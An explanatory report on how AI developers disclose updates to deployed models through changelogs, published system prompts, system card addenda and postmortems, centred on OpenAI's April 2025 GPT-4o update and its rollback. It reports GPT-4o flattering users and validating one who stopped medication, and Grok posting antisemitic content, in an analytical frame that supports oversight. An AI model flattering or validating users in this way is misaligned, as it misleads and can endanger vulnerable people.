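# How AI developers report changes to deployed models in changelogs, system card addenda and postmortems

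## How a deployed AI model changes and which documents report it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting, piece by piece, a likely continuation of the text they are given. Developers such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) keep changing their models after launch, often every few weeks. They report these changes publicly in documents ranging from one-line release notes to long technical reports. A single change can affect many people. ChatGPT had 1 billion weekly users when OpenAI changed the models behind its everyday chats in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

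A model in the narrow sense is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the output is useful. A snapshot is one fixed version of those weights. Users always use a deployed model, which is a snapshot together with the instructions, settings, routing and safeguards the developer puts around it. The developer can change any of these parts without changing the others.

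### What can change after launch

The weights change when a developer repeats post-training, the stage that comes after building a base model and shapes how the model answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. Trainers first tune the base model on good answers written by people or other models. They then give it prompts, score its responses against reward signals (correctness, safety, whether users like the answer) and adjust the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A different mix of signals produces a model with a different character. In the year after GPT-4o launched in ChatGPT, OpenAI shipped five major updates made this way, all under the name GPT-4o.

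A developer can change how a deployed model behaves without further training by editing the system prompt, the instructions placed before every conversation. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company used a new system prompt on 22 January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Figures from Anthropic (2026) indicate how much a system prompt can affect behavior. Anthropic tested how often Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view when answering political requests. It ran the test on its website claude.ai, where a system prompt applies, and without added instructions through its API, the interface by which other companies' software reaches the model. Sonnet 5.5 did slightly worse than the older Sonnet 5 through the API (41.4 versus 45.7 percent) but clearly better on claude.ai (60.2 versus 52.9 percent).

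Default settings are the values a product uses unless the user picks others. The default that comes up most is reasoning effort, which is roughly how long a model works on a problem before answering. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered two thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also accidentally lowered a third, which it restored on 4 February.

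A router selects which model answers each request. OpenAI made one central to ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in 2025. Until 3 October 2025, the router sent conversations with signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models. From that day it sent them to a retrained GPT-5 Instant, but people who had selected "GPT-5 Auto" still saw the same label.

Safeguards are protections outside a model's weights, such as filters and monitors. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the retrained GPT-5.6 Sol matched its predecessor in tests of every category of forbidden content except gore and sexual material. For sexual material, OpenAI uses an extra safeguard meant to keep graphic text from reaching users, and it continues to adjust its safeguards after launch.

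The last part that can change is the serving code, the software that runs the weights on the company's chips and converts input and output. Engineers usually edit it to improve speed or reduce cost, but sometimes they change the model's answers by accident. For example, a September 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* for software developers describes an image-encoding bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding pictures. OpenAI fixed it three days after releasing the models and advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations.

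Of these changes, only new weights regularly bring a new name, and not always. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that an API model ID refers to one set of weights for as long as the ID exists, and that an updated version gets a new ID. However, the router, the safety classifiers (programs that flag dangerous content) and the sampling logic (the code that picks each next word) can all change under a fixed ID. Anthropic tells customers to suspect such an update first if a stable model starts behaving differently. OpenAI uses names more loosely in its own products. From 6 August 2026, it used the name GPT-5.6 Sol for both a new version in ordinary chats and an older one in ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex. In its safety report, OpenAI added the month to distinguish them. Its API also offers the name "chat-latest" for whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI moved that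 name to a new snapshot four times between late June and late November 2026.

### The tests an update may pass through

OpenAI's account of the April 2025 GPT-4o update also describes the checks that a finished candidate model goes through before it reaches users. Most developers use some version of these checks, though a small prompt edit may not go through all of them.

An offline evaluation runs the candidate on a fixed set of prompts, without live users, and compares its scores with the old version's. It is good at detecting regressions, or measured declines from the previous version, in areas the prompts cover, such as mathematics, coding and factual accuracy. It cannot detect a fault that none of the prompts test for. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how, in April 2026, the company added a limit on answer length to the system prompt of its coding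 tool, Claude Code. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression, but after users complained, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3 percent drop.

Offline tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. The August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no rise in undesirable responses in its online trials. OpenAI builds the simulations around cases that its models handle badly, so the scores do not estimate how often failures occur in ordinary traffic. It released the model without having explained the difference and said it would investigate.

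In a spot check, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", internal experts talk with the candidate model and judge how it behaves. They can notice a shift in tone that no metric measures. But the result is an impression that a few people formed from the conversations they happened to try, so managers will find it hard to weigh against good scores.

Safety evaluations measure whether the model gives dangerous or forbidden help. Some are blocking evaluations, which stop a release if the model fails them, while others only let the developer track a trend. In May 2025, OpenAI's blocking evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users; it used tests for deception and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) more to track progress. A published score may not show which kind of evaluation produced it. OpenAI runs its tests for forbidden content on the model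 without the outer safeguards. This tests the weights more strictly but doesn't show how the deployed model performs with its filters on.

An A/B test gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers and patterns of use with those of the other users. This is much closer to real use than a fixed list of prompts, but it mostly measures approval. It misses harm that users enjoy and harm that appears only after the test ends.

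Engineers may also release a change to a small "canary" group before everyone else, to find faults while they affect few people. Anthropic does this routinely, but a small trial is weak protection against a fault that stays rare until a later change makes it frequent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes such a fault. In August 2025 a routing bug affected 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Because the bug was rare and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, the company had trouble telling the early complaints from normal variation. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers made the bug far more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16 percent of requests.

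Developers can still catch a problem by monitoring the model in use. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools detected an increase in content flags for o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and the company withdrew the new version less than a week after deploying it. Engineers call this return to an earlier version a rollback.

### The documents

Release notes, also called a product changelog, are a dated public list of changes to a product or model. Entries are often very short. OpenAI's entry for 16 March 2026 is a single sentence about a better follow-up tone in GPT-5.3 Instant and fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI keeps one list for ChatGPT users and another for software developers, while Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* cover the API and its tools. Anthropic also publishes the system prompts of its chat apps, but only in part. For current models, its *System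 prompts* pages contain one version of the core prompt, which applies to some chats with web search turned off.

A system card is the developer's report on a model's safety tests, capabilities and safeguards, published at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, covers three models, all of which OpenAI treats as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. If the company later updates a model or adds a closely related one, it may extend the card with an addendum. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) appeared on 27 October 2025, 24 days after the update it describes went live. An addendum's title may not identify it as one. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists one report on a changed GPT-6 Luna with the word "Addendum" and another as an "October 2026 update".

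A revision log is a dated list, inside a system card, of changes to that card. The log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gained six entries in the card's first four weeks. Developers usually label this list "changelog", which is also OpenAI's word for its list of API changes, so a reader has to check whether an entry describes a change to the product or to the system card.

After an incident, a developer may publish a postmortem, an account of what happened, what caused it, why nobody caught it sooner, and what the company will do differently. Anthropic published postmortems on the routing bug and on the prompt change in Claude Code.

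A retirement notice announces that a model will stop being available. The announcement is called deprecation, and retirement is the day the model becomes unavailable. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove its reasoning model o3 from ChatGPT on 26 August, 90 days later. The notice did not affect the API, so a model retired from one product may remain available in another.

### A changed system, a wrong description and new knowledge

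A new figure or reworded warning in one of these documents can have three causes, only one of which is a change in the model.

OpenAI changed the deployed system when it fixed the image bug in GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 25 September 2026, so the same picture went through different software before and after that date. Three days earlier, OpenAI had replaced GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions, because it had set up the original evaluation wrongly. That correction changed the reported scores but not the model.

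New knowledge about an unchanged system is easier to overlook. In autumn 2025 OpenAI created a test for conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and ran it on the version of GPT-5 Instant from 15 August. Only 27.3 percent of the responses to these deliberately hard cases complied with OpenAI's policies. The August version had not become worse since its launch, when OpenAI did not yet have the test. The updated version of 3 October scored 92.6 percent, so the same row of results shows both a discovery about the old model and a change in the new one. New knowledge can also change estimates of risk. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" for the risk that its models act in ways it did not intend, because incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain.

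It usually helps to ask whether a request sent after the date in question would have reached a different system than the same request sent before it. Sometimes the documents don't contain enough information to tell. OpenAI warns that when its newer system cards include scores for older models, those scores come from the models' latest versions and may differ from the scores published at launch. It also changes its test questions and graders over time. If an old model's score differs between two cards, the cause may be retraining, a different grader or chance. OpenAI's release notes also list revisions to its Model Spec, the company's statement of how its models should behave. These entries record a new aim but don't show that any model has met it yet.

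### Six questions for any document

To learn how a company tests and approves its updates, a reader can look in each document for answers to the same six questions: what changed; when and for whom; why; how the developer tested the change and with what result; who or what decided the release; and what limits the developer knows of. Take an invented release note for a fictional model:

> **Lumen 3 update (May 12).** We're making Lumen 3 warmer and more concise. The new version is rolling out to paid subscribers this week.

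| Question | Answer in the note |
|---|---|
| What changed? | The intended effect only. The cause could be new weights or a new system prompt. |
| When and for whom? | The week of 12 May, for paid subscribers. Nothing about the API. |
| Why? | No reason beyond the implied one, that warmer and shorter is better. |
| How tested, with what result? | No answer. |
| Who or what decided the release? | No answer. |
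| What limits are known? | No answer. |

Suppose the company had added: "We retrained the model with a new reward for brevity. It matched the old version on our safety tests but left a needed warning out of 4 percent of medical answers, up from 2 percent. Our product lead approved the release after a two-week A/B test in which users preferred the new version." A reader would then know the kind of change, one known defect, the evidence for releasing the model anyway, and who judged that the evidence outweighed the defect. The reader should still ask how many medical answers were tested, because a rise from 2 to 4 percent means only two more failures in a set of 100, which could easily be chance, but forty more in a set of 2,000.

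## What release notes and product changelogs say about model updates

Real release notes can be as sparse as the invented one for Lumen 3. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI described a new version of GPT-4o in its model release notes as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". The entry is about 60 words long and doesn't mention test results, known faults or retraining. Four days later, OpenAI withdrew the version because the model had become too agreeable, and it later admitted that it had put too little in the notes.

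Six weeks later, OpenAI published a 35-word note on the o4-mini rollback. The company explained that it had meant the snapshot to improve the length of answers and was withdrawing it because content flags had risen. The April entry was longer but gave much less information, so brevity alone doesn't explain its lack of detail.

The table below checks eleven entries from 2025 and 2026 against the six questions. It draws on the model release notes, Google's Gemini API changelog and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, which list model changes alongside new payment methods and sticker packs. Two rows cover edits to system prompts that Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok) have published. Simon Willison, a software developer, follows such edits on his blog.

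The selection deliberately includes some of the least detailed entries and some of the most detailed, so it shows the range but not how common each kind is. "Effect only" means the company described how the product should improve without saying what it changed. A general wish to make the product better doesn't count as a reason.

| Entry | What changed? | When and for whom? | Why? | Test and result? | Who decided? | Limits? |
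|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 25 Apr 2025, GPT-4o | Effect only | Date only | No | No | No | No |
| Google, 6 May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro preview | New version | Users of the March version | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, 6 June 2025, o4-mini | Snapshot withdrawn | Rough date only | Yes | Monitoring, no figures | No | No |
| OpenAI, 7 June 2025, voice mode | Effect only | Paid users | No | Mentioned, no figures | No | Yes |
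| xAI, July 2025, Grok 4 prompts | Exact text | Date and model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, 19 Nov 2025, Claude prompts | Exact text | Date and models | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, 4 Feb 2026, thinking time | Settings, no amounts | Yes | Yes | Mentioned, no figures | No | No |
| OpenAI, 26 June 2026, dictation | New model | All plans | No | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI, 6 July 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant Mini | New model | Users who reach their limits | No | Mentioned, no figures | No | No |
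| OpenAI, 6 Aug 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol | Effect only | Plus and Pro, chat only | No | No | No | No |
| Google, 8 Oct 2026, Gemini 3.7 Flash | Requests go to 3.8 Flash | All API users | No | No | No | No |

In the eleven entries, no company named the person, committee or test that approved the release. Only the dictation entry includes a measured comparison with the previous version.

### Why notes describe the intended effect

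Dictation is easy to score because it has a standard measure, word error rate, which is the number of mistakes in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. OpenAI could therefore report that the new model's rate was at least 10 percent lower than the previous model's for the "top languages tested". This reduction is relative, so if the previous model got ten words in a hundred wrong, the new one would get at most nine wrong.

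Developers have no comparable measure for warmth and tact. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote that it would like to explain exactly how the updated GPT-4o's answers differed, but that measuring and communicating such changes was "an ongoing area of research in itself". In March 2026, writing about GPT-5.3 Instant, it described tone and flow as problems that "don't always show up in benchmarks".

This is a real difficulty, but it can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI often has results that it leaves out. The same August 2024 entry refers to experiments in which users tended to prefer the new version, but doesn't give the share who did. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that testing of GPT-5.5 Instant Mini had shown "fewer factual issues", again without a number, although it counts factual errors elsewhere.

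The audience probably affects what the notes include, too. Subscribers who read them mostly want to know whether their chats will feel different, and a description like "more direct" is more useful for that than a table of scores. The notes also advertise the product, so companies have little reason to report small gains or mixed results.

Notes for software developers are far more exact, but mainly about changes that could break a customer's program. In September 2026 Google released a new version of Antigravity, an agent that writes and runs code, and listed the old and new form of each built-in tool, including the spelling of the parameters. It told customers who read only the agent's final output to update the name, "and nothing else changes". That is true of their code, but Google did not say in the entry whether the new agent does the work better or worse.

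OpenAI sometimes reports faults in its release notes. With the June 2025 voice update, it warned of unexpected changes in pitch and, more rarely, invented sounds resembling advertisements or background music. Users would have heard these within days anyway. OpenAI took longer to report a less noticeable fault, an accidental cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time in January. The cut first appeared in the notes on 4 February, so for 25 days subscribers who had chosen longer thinking got less of it without notice. The entry doesn't include the size of the cut, so outsiders can't judge how much worse the answers were likely to be.

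### What OpenAI compared in August 2026

OpenAI announced the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol in several places, with different amounts of detail. In the ChatGPT release notes, OpenAI promises "more reliable facts, more focused answers" and mentions no test. The separate model release notes have no entry for the update, although OpenAI added an entry about its Model Spec twelve days later.

OpenAI gave the evidence in a longer product announcement. In its internal evaluation on financial, medical and legal prompts that call for factual detail, responses with at least one factual error were about 68 percent less common with the new GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and about 62 percent less common with the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna.

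The 68 percent improvement was measured against GPT-5.5 Instant, an older model, rather than the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that reached paying subscribers in July. Readers could easily miss this because OpenAI presented the release as an update to GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is right for people who used ChatGPT's instant answers, where the new model replaced GPT-5.5 Instant. But it doesn't show subscribers who had been choosing GPT-5.6 Sol since July whether the August version is more accurate. The July version may already have had most of the gain, and the August version could even make slightly more errors.

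The percentages are also relative, and the announcement doesn't include the underlying rates. A 68 percent reduction could mean a fall from 50 faulty responses in a hundred to 16, or from 5 to 1.6, a difference that matters a lot to someone checking a drug dose.

The size of the improvement also depends on the choice of prompts, at least for Luna. OpenAI's safety report of the same day gave results for two more sets of prompts, on which Luna reduced errors by only about 30 percent. Sol reduced errors by roughly 60 percent on all three sets, so the announcement represents Sol fairly but makes Luna's improvement look larger than it was on the other two sets.

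OpenAI also published answers from GPT-5.5 Instant and the new Sol to a question about cycling across San Francisco without getting wet, and explained why it thought Sol's shorter answer was better. The example makes "more focused" much easier to understand, but it is one conversation that the company picked, so it isn't evidence of how often Sol's answers are more focused.

Even the older model's version is hard to identify. The safety report names a "GPT-5.5 Instant June Update" as the previous production model, but the model release notes list no June update. The nearest entry is dated 28 May. Both labels may refer to the same version, or OpenAI may have made a change that it never listed in the notes.

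### System prompts as a changelog

A published system prompt leaves much less doubt about what changed, because readers can compare versions. Alex Albert of Anthropic announced in August 2024 that the company would log changes to the default prompts of its website and mobile apps, according to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*. Willison turned Anthropic's page into a series of dated files and compared the prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. He also noted a passage that Anthropic added for two existing models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on 19 November 2025, which allows Claude to "insist on kindness and dignity" when a user is insulting.

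A reader of that passage knows exactly which words are new, but not why they were added or how they affect real conversations. The effect of a prompt is hard to guess from its text. Anthropic's tests show that answers can get better or worse with its standard prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 treated requests from opposite political sides evenly in 86.2 percent of cases through the API, without the prompt, and in 95.7 percent on claude.ai, with it. In long simulated conversations about elections, Haiku 4.5 behaved appropriately from start to finish in 93 percent of conversations through the API, but only 87 percent on claude.ai.

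The archive is also less complete than Albert's announcement suggested. Anthropic leaves out the prompts for chats with web search, so it can change what many users get without a visible edit to the archive. New features may also go undocumented. In summer 2025 Willison complained that Anthropic had released two major features for its Claude apps with no documentation beyond short posts on Twitter, and he had to work out what they did himself.

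xAI's record shows more clearly how far a published prompt can drift from the one in use. In July 2025 the company found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, had said on the topic. It changed the prompt to require "independent analysis" and published the edit on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and which keeps a dated history of every change. It explained the fault as well, so users got both the exact change and the reason for it.

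But in the same month Grok had also produced antisemitic posts, and xAI attributed them to a different set of instructions. One told the model that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison searched the history of the published prompts and found that this line had never appeared there. He blamed xAI's practice of copying prompts to GitHub by hand and urged the company to publish them automatically.

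The last update to the Grok prompts on the SpaceXAI page is dated 18 November 2025, but the company was still updating other projects there in September 2026. The company seems more likely to have stopped publishing changes to the prompts than to have left them unchanged for almost ten months.

### Dated snapshots and moving names

When release notes give little detail, companies that build software on a model through an API can also delay an update until they have tested it. To do this, they need the name of a fixed snapshot, which often includes a date. They can then test the old and new snapshots side by side, choose when to switch, and repeat old experiments on the same weights as long as the snapshot remains available.

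A model name that the developer moves to each new version, such as one ending in "latest", gives customers improvements without any work. But answers can change overnight although nobody has touched the customer's code, and the changelog may then be the only clue to the cause. In March 2025 OpenAI moved the name "chatgpt-4o-latest" to a new version of GPT-4o. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, found it frustrating that the notes for such a significant upgrade were at first a single tweet. In a fuller entry in its release notes, OpenAI promised the same improvements in a dated model "in the coming weeks". Customers could use the new behavior immediately under a name that would later move again, or wait for the dated model, which would not change. In October 2026 OpenAI warned developers in its API changelog that the snapshot behind one offering "will be regularly updated".

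Even a model name that includes a date can be redirected to a different model. On 6 May 2025 Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and redirected the name of the March preview, "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25", to it. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer reported requesting the March model and getting an answer labeled as coming from the May one. Google had announced the redirection in its changelog and reserves the right to change preview models. Still, redirecting a dated name is arguably worse than redirecting one marked "latest", because customers who believe they have fixed the version have no reason to test it again.

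Google has since done something similar with finished products. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later it began redirecting requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. If Google had switched off the old name instead, those requests would have failed. Redirection keeps customers' software running, which many of them will prefer, but it also removes the error message that would have prompted them to check their results. The changelog entry doesn't compare the two models' performance.

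Even a fixed snapshot covers only the model's weights. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through the API, without a system prompt of his own, and it answered correctly. He concluded that OpenAI was adding a hidden system prompt. Another user extracted what appeared to be its text, including a setting that put the default level of detail at 3 out of 10. Willison couldn't confirm the wording but thought it was probably accurate. If so, OpenAI could lengthen every customer's answers by raising that number, without changing the snapshot's name.

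Developers can also edit changelog entries after publishing them. Shortly after 3 September 2026, Google's changelog entry for that date listed the music model Lyria 3.5 as a "public preview". By mid-October the entry had the same date but listed the model as "generally available", and Google had not marked the edit. A customer who needs to know what the company announced on a particular day therefore has to keep a copy.

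## OpenAI's account of the April 2025 GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI introduced an updated version of GPT-4o in an announcement of about 60 words. The model praised almost anything its users proposed. When someone pitched excrement on a stick as a gag gift, it called the plan "absolutely brilliant", which Willison (2025) chose as his favorite example. In a more worrying case described in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), the model told a user who reported stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

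After the update, GPT-4o agreed excessively with users, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a long one on 2 May. In the second, it described each stage of its review process and admitted that it had released the model despite the doubts of some of its testers.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Staff spent the next two days watching how people used the new version, and by Sunday they could see it was not behaving as the company wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly.

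On Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day (The Decoder, 2025). Most users therefore had the faulty version for three or four days.

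### What the second post added

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025). The company explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised changes to training and system prompts, more testing by users before release, and a choice of personalities. The post did not mention the tests the update had passed, the testers' doubts or the decision to launch. Someone who read only this post could easily have assumed that nobody at OpenAI had noticed anything odd before the launch.

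Willison found OpenAI's first post on the update "relatively thin". Two days later he was much happier with the company's longer account, which he compared to a good outage postmortem (Willison, 2025).

The second post also describes more serious harm. On 29 April OpenAI had written that sycophantic conversations can be uncomfortable and cause distress. On 2 May it wrote that the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, and it named mental health and emotional over-reliance as safety concerns.

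The two posts are not quite consistent about the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the first, OpenAI said it regularly uses these ratings to teach its models. In the second, it described them as an "additional reward signal" introduced with this update. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had collected them for a couple of years. OpenAI may have used them differently before, but it doesn't explain this in either post.

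OpenAI also admitted to communicating badly. It had expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it had not "proactively" announced it. Altman had promoted the update on X on the day of release, writing that it "improved both intelligence and personality", but he gave no detail about what had changed.

### What each stage of the review showed

OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into one candidate model. It wrote that the April candidate's offline evaluations, including those on behavior, "generally looked good". But none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

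This gap in testing is hard to excuse, because OpenAI had already written a rule against the model's behavior. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec has a whole section against sycophancy. OpenAI also would not have had to write a test from scratch, since Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions for sycophancy, one of them from Anthropic.

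OpenAI's account gives no results from the April model's safety evaluations. The evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and a sycophantic model could pass all of them because the person it harms isn't trying to misuse it. OpenAI's tests of how its models answer questions about suicide and health seem much more relevant to sycophancy, but it didn't report this version's results. For potentially frontier models, OpenAI also tests for severe risks such as cyberattacks and does red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It didn't say whether the April update went through either process.

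The small number of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. But in spot checks, some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in its tone and style. According to OpenAI, testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o "for a while".

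OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the model "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", even though its scores were good and test users were satisfied with it. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, but wrote a week later that "this was the wrong call".

Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. In OpenAI's defense, a company that stopped every release because someone felt uneasy would release very little. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed how often its testers have similar doubts about models that turn out fine, and if they have them about every version, the warning was weak evidence of a problem. However, the good scores were little reason to dismiss this particular warning, because a model can improve at coding and please its users while its tone gets worse, and OpenAI had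 no measurement that addressed the testers' concern.

### The suspected cause

The update included improvements to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, "among others", and each had looked beneficial on its own. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

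A hypothetical example shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose training scores an honest answer and a flattering one. The main reward signal gives the honest answer 0.7 points and the flattering one 0.5. Two new signals, which reflect what users like, each give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8.

If the developer adds one new signal and gives it a quarter of the total weight, the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.575. Testing the other new signal alone gives the same result. With both added, the main signal has only half the weight, and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.60. Training then pushes the model toward flattery, although each change passed its own test.

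This covers only part of OpenAI's explanation, since memory and fresher data are not reward signals. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not report retraining the model with one change removed each time, which is how it could find out which changes mattered.

The system prompt may also have contributed. OpenAI's account mentions it only as the emergency fix made on Sunday night. But Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, wrote on X that the update had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects", as Georgetown Law notes. Outsiders compared what they believed were the prompts from before and after the fix, and Willison concluded that OpenAI had removed the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI had not confirmed this when he wrote. If the prompt was part of the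 problem, the 2 May account doesn't fully answer the most basic of the six questions, what changed.

### Why an approval metric can't catch this fault

The following numbers are invented. A developer gives an old and a new version of a model 100,000 chats each and records whether the user approves of each one. "Harmful validation" means that the model encourages something dangerous, such as a plan to stop necessary medication.

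| Invented A/B test | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Chats the user approves of | 80,000 | 82,000 |
| Chats with harmful validation | 100 | 500 |
| Harmful chats the user approves of | 90 | 450 |

Approval rises from 80 to 82 percent, so the new version wins the comparison, even though harmful validation has become five times as common. Most of the harmful chats count as successes because people usually like being told they are right. Of the 2,000 extra approvals, 360 come from harmful chats.

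Even if every user had disliked the harmful chats, the new version's approval rate would be 81.55 percent, still above the old version's 80 percent. Harmful validation is too rare to offset users' satisfaction with ordinary chats in the overall rate.

A test that counted cases of harmful validation would reveal the fault immediately, since a rise from 100 cases to 500 is far too large to be chance. But testers would first have to define the behavior and then look for it in many chats. A tester who read 200 random chats with the new version would expect to find one harmful case. Testers are more likely to notice mild flattery, because it can appear in any ordinary conversation.

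These small rates matter because so many people use ChatGPT. It had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI. If each had one chat a week, the hypothetical increase would mean 2 million more harmful chats every week.

A longer A/B test would only partly help. Some users get tired of flattery, and OpenAI promised in its first post to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But a person whose delusion the model encourages may stay satisfied for months and use the model more and more.

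### The six questions

| Question | What OpenAI disclosed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | New post-training, with changes to feedback, memory and data "among others" | The other changes, the reward weights and the system prompt's text |
| When and for whom? | ChatGPT users, 24 to 25 April, and the steps of the rollback | Who took part in the A/B test |
| Why? | To improve the default personality and make better use of feedback, memory and newer data | Any measure of whether the update achieved this |
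| How tested, with what result? | The kinds of test, and for most of them whether the result was good | Scores, pass marks, the A/B test's size and length, and which metrics counted |
| Who or what decided? | "We", because test users liked the model | The person or committee |
| What limits are known? | None at launch, sycophancy afterwards | How often it occurred |

OpenAI's account gives far more detail than any of the release notes compared earlier. It explains the grounds for the company's decision and calls the decision wrong. But it describes the evidence only in words such as "good" and "positive", so outsiders can't check whether the new version beat the old one clearly or by a margin that a more cautious company would have ignored.

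Four former US government technologists wrote the Georgetown Law brief, which appeared three months after the rollback. They asked who had authorized the release, what score the model had needed and how it had performed against earlier versions. They also pointed out that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

They also raised the issue of how OpenAI had informed people who used the faulty version, which the six questions don't cover. Someone whom ChatGPT had encouraged on 26 April to stop taking medication could have returned on 30 April to a more sensible model without learning that the earlier advice came from a version OpenAI had withdrawn.

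### The promises of 2 May 2025

OpenAI committed itself to the following changes:

- It would approve model behavior explicitly for each launch and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block one, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process.
- It would in some cases add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model and give feedback before launch.
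- It would give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing in final decisions.
- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B experiments.
- It would better evaluate whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce updates to ChatGPT's models proactively, "whether 'subtle' or not", and include known limitations.

The promise about blocking launches is the most important of these, because it would have changed the decision in April. It is also very hard for outsiders to check, because the public normally never hears about a model if testers stop its release. The promise to publish known limitations is easy to check, and OpenAI has kept it only sometimes in its release notes.

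### What the New York Times reported

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published in November 2025, confirmed the main points of the company's account. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. Test users preferred the new version and hands-on testers thought something was off, but OpenAI went with the metrics. Teams that later examined what went into the update also found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

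The reporters also described how OpenAI had selected the model. Engineers made many candidates, and OpenAI A/B tested the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. The clear winner was a version that staff came to call HH. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI had not mentioned the rise in users returning daily in either post, although it had listed "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and by then the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure for the company. The rise gave OpenAI a commercial reason to trust users' positive feedback, so its decision to release the model may not have been only a misreading of that feedback.

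OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure, saying the company pays attention to whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come ..." Return rates are a reasonable measure for most software, and a chatbot that nobody returned to would probably be a bad one, but flattery can also bring people back. A higher return rate could therefore mean that OpenAI had made ChatGPT more useful or more flattering.

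According to the reporters, the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the spot check after HH had won the A/B test. The team found the model too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees recalled that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy.

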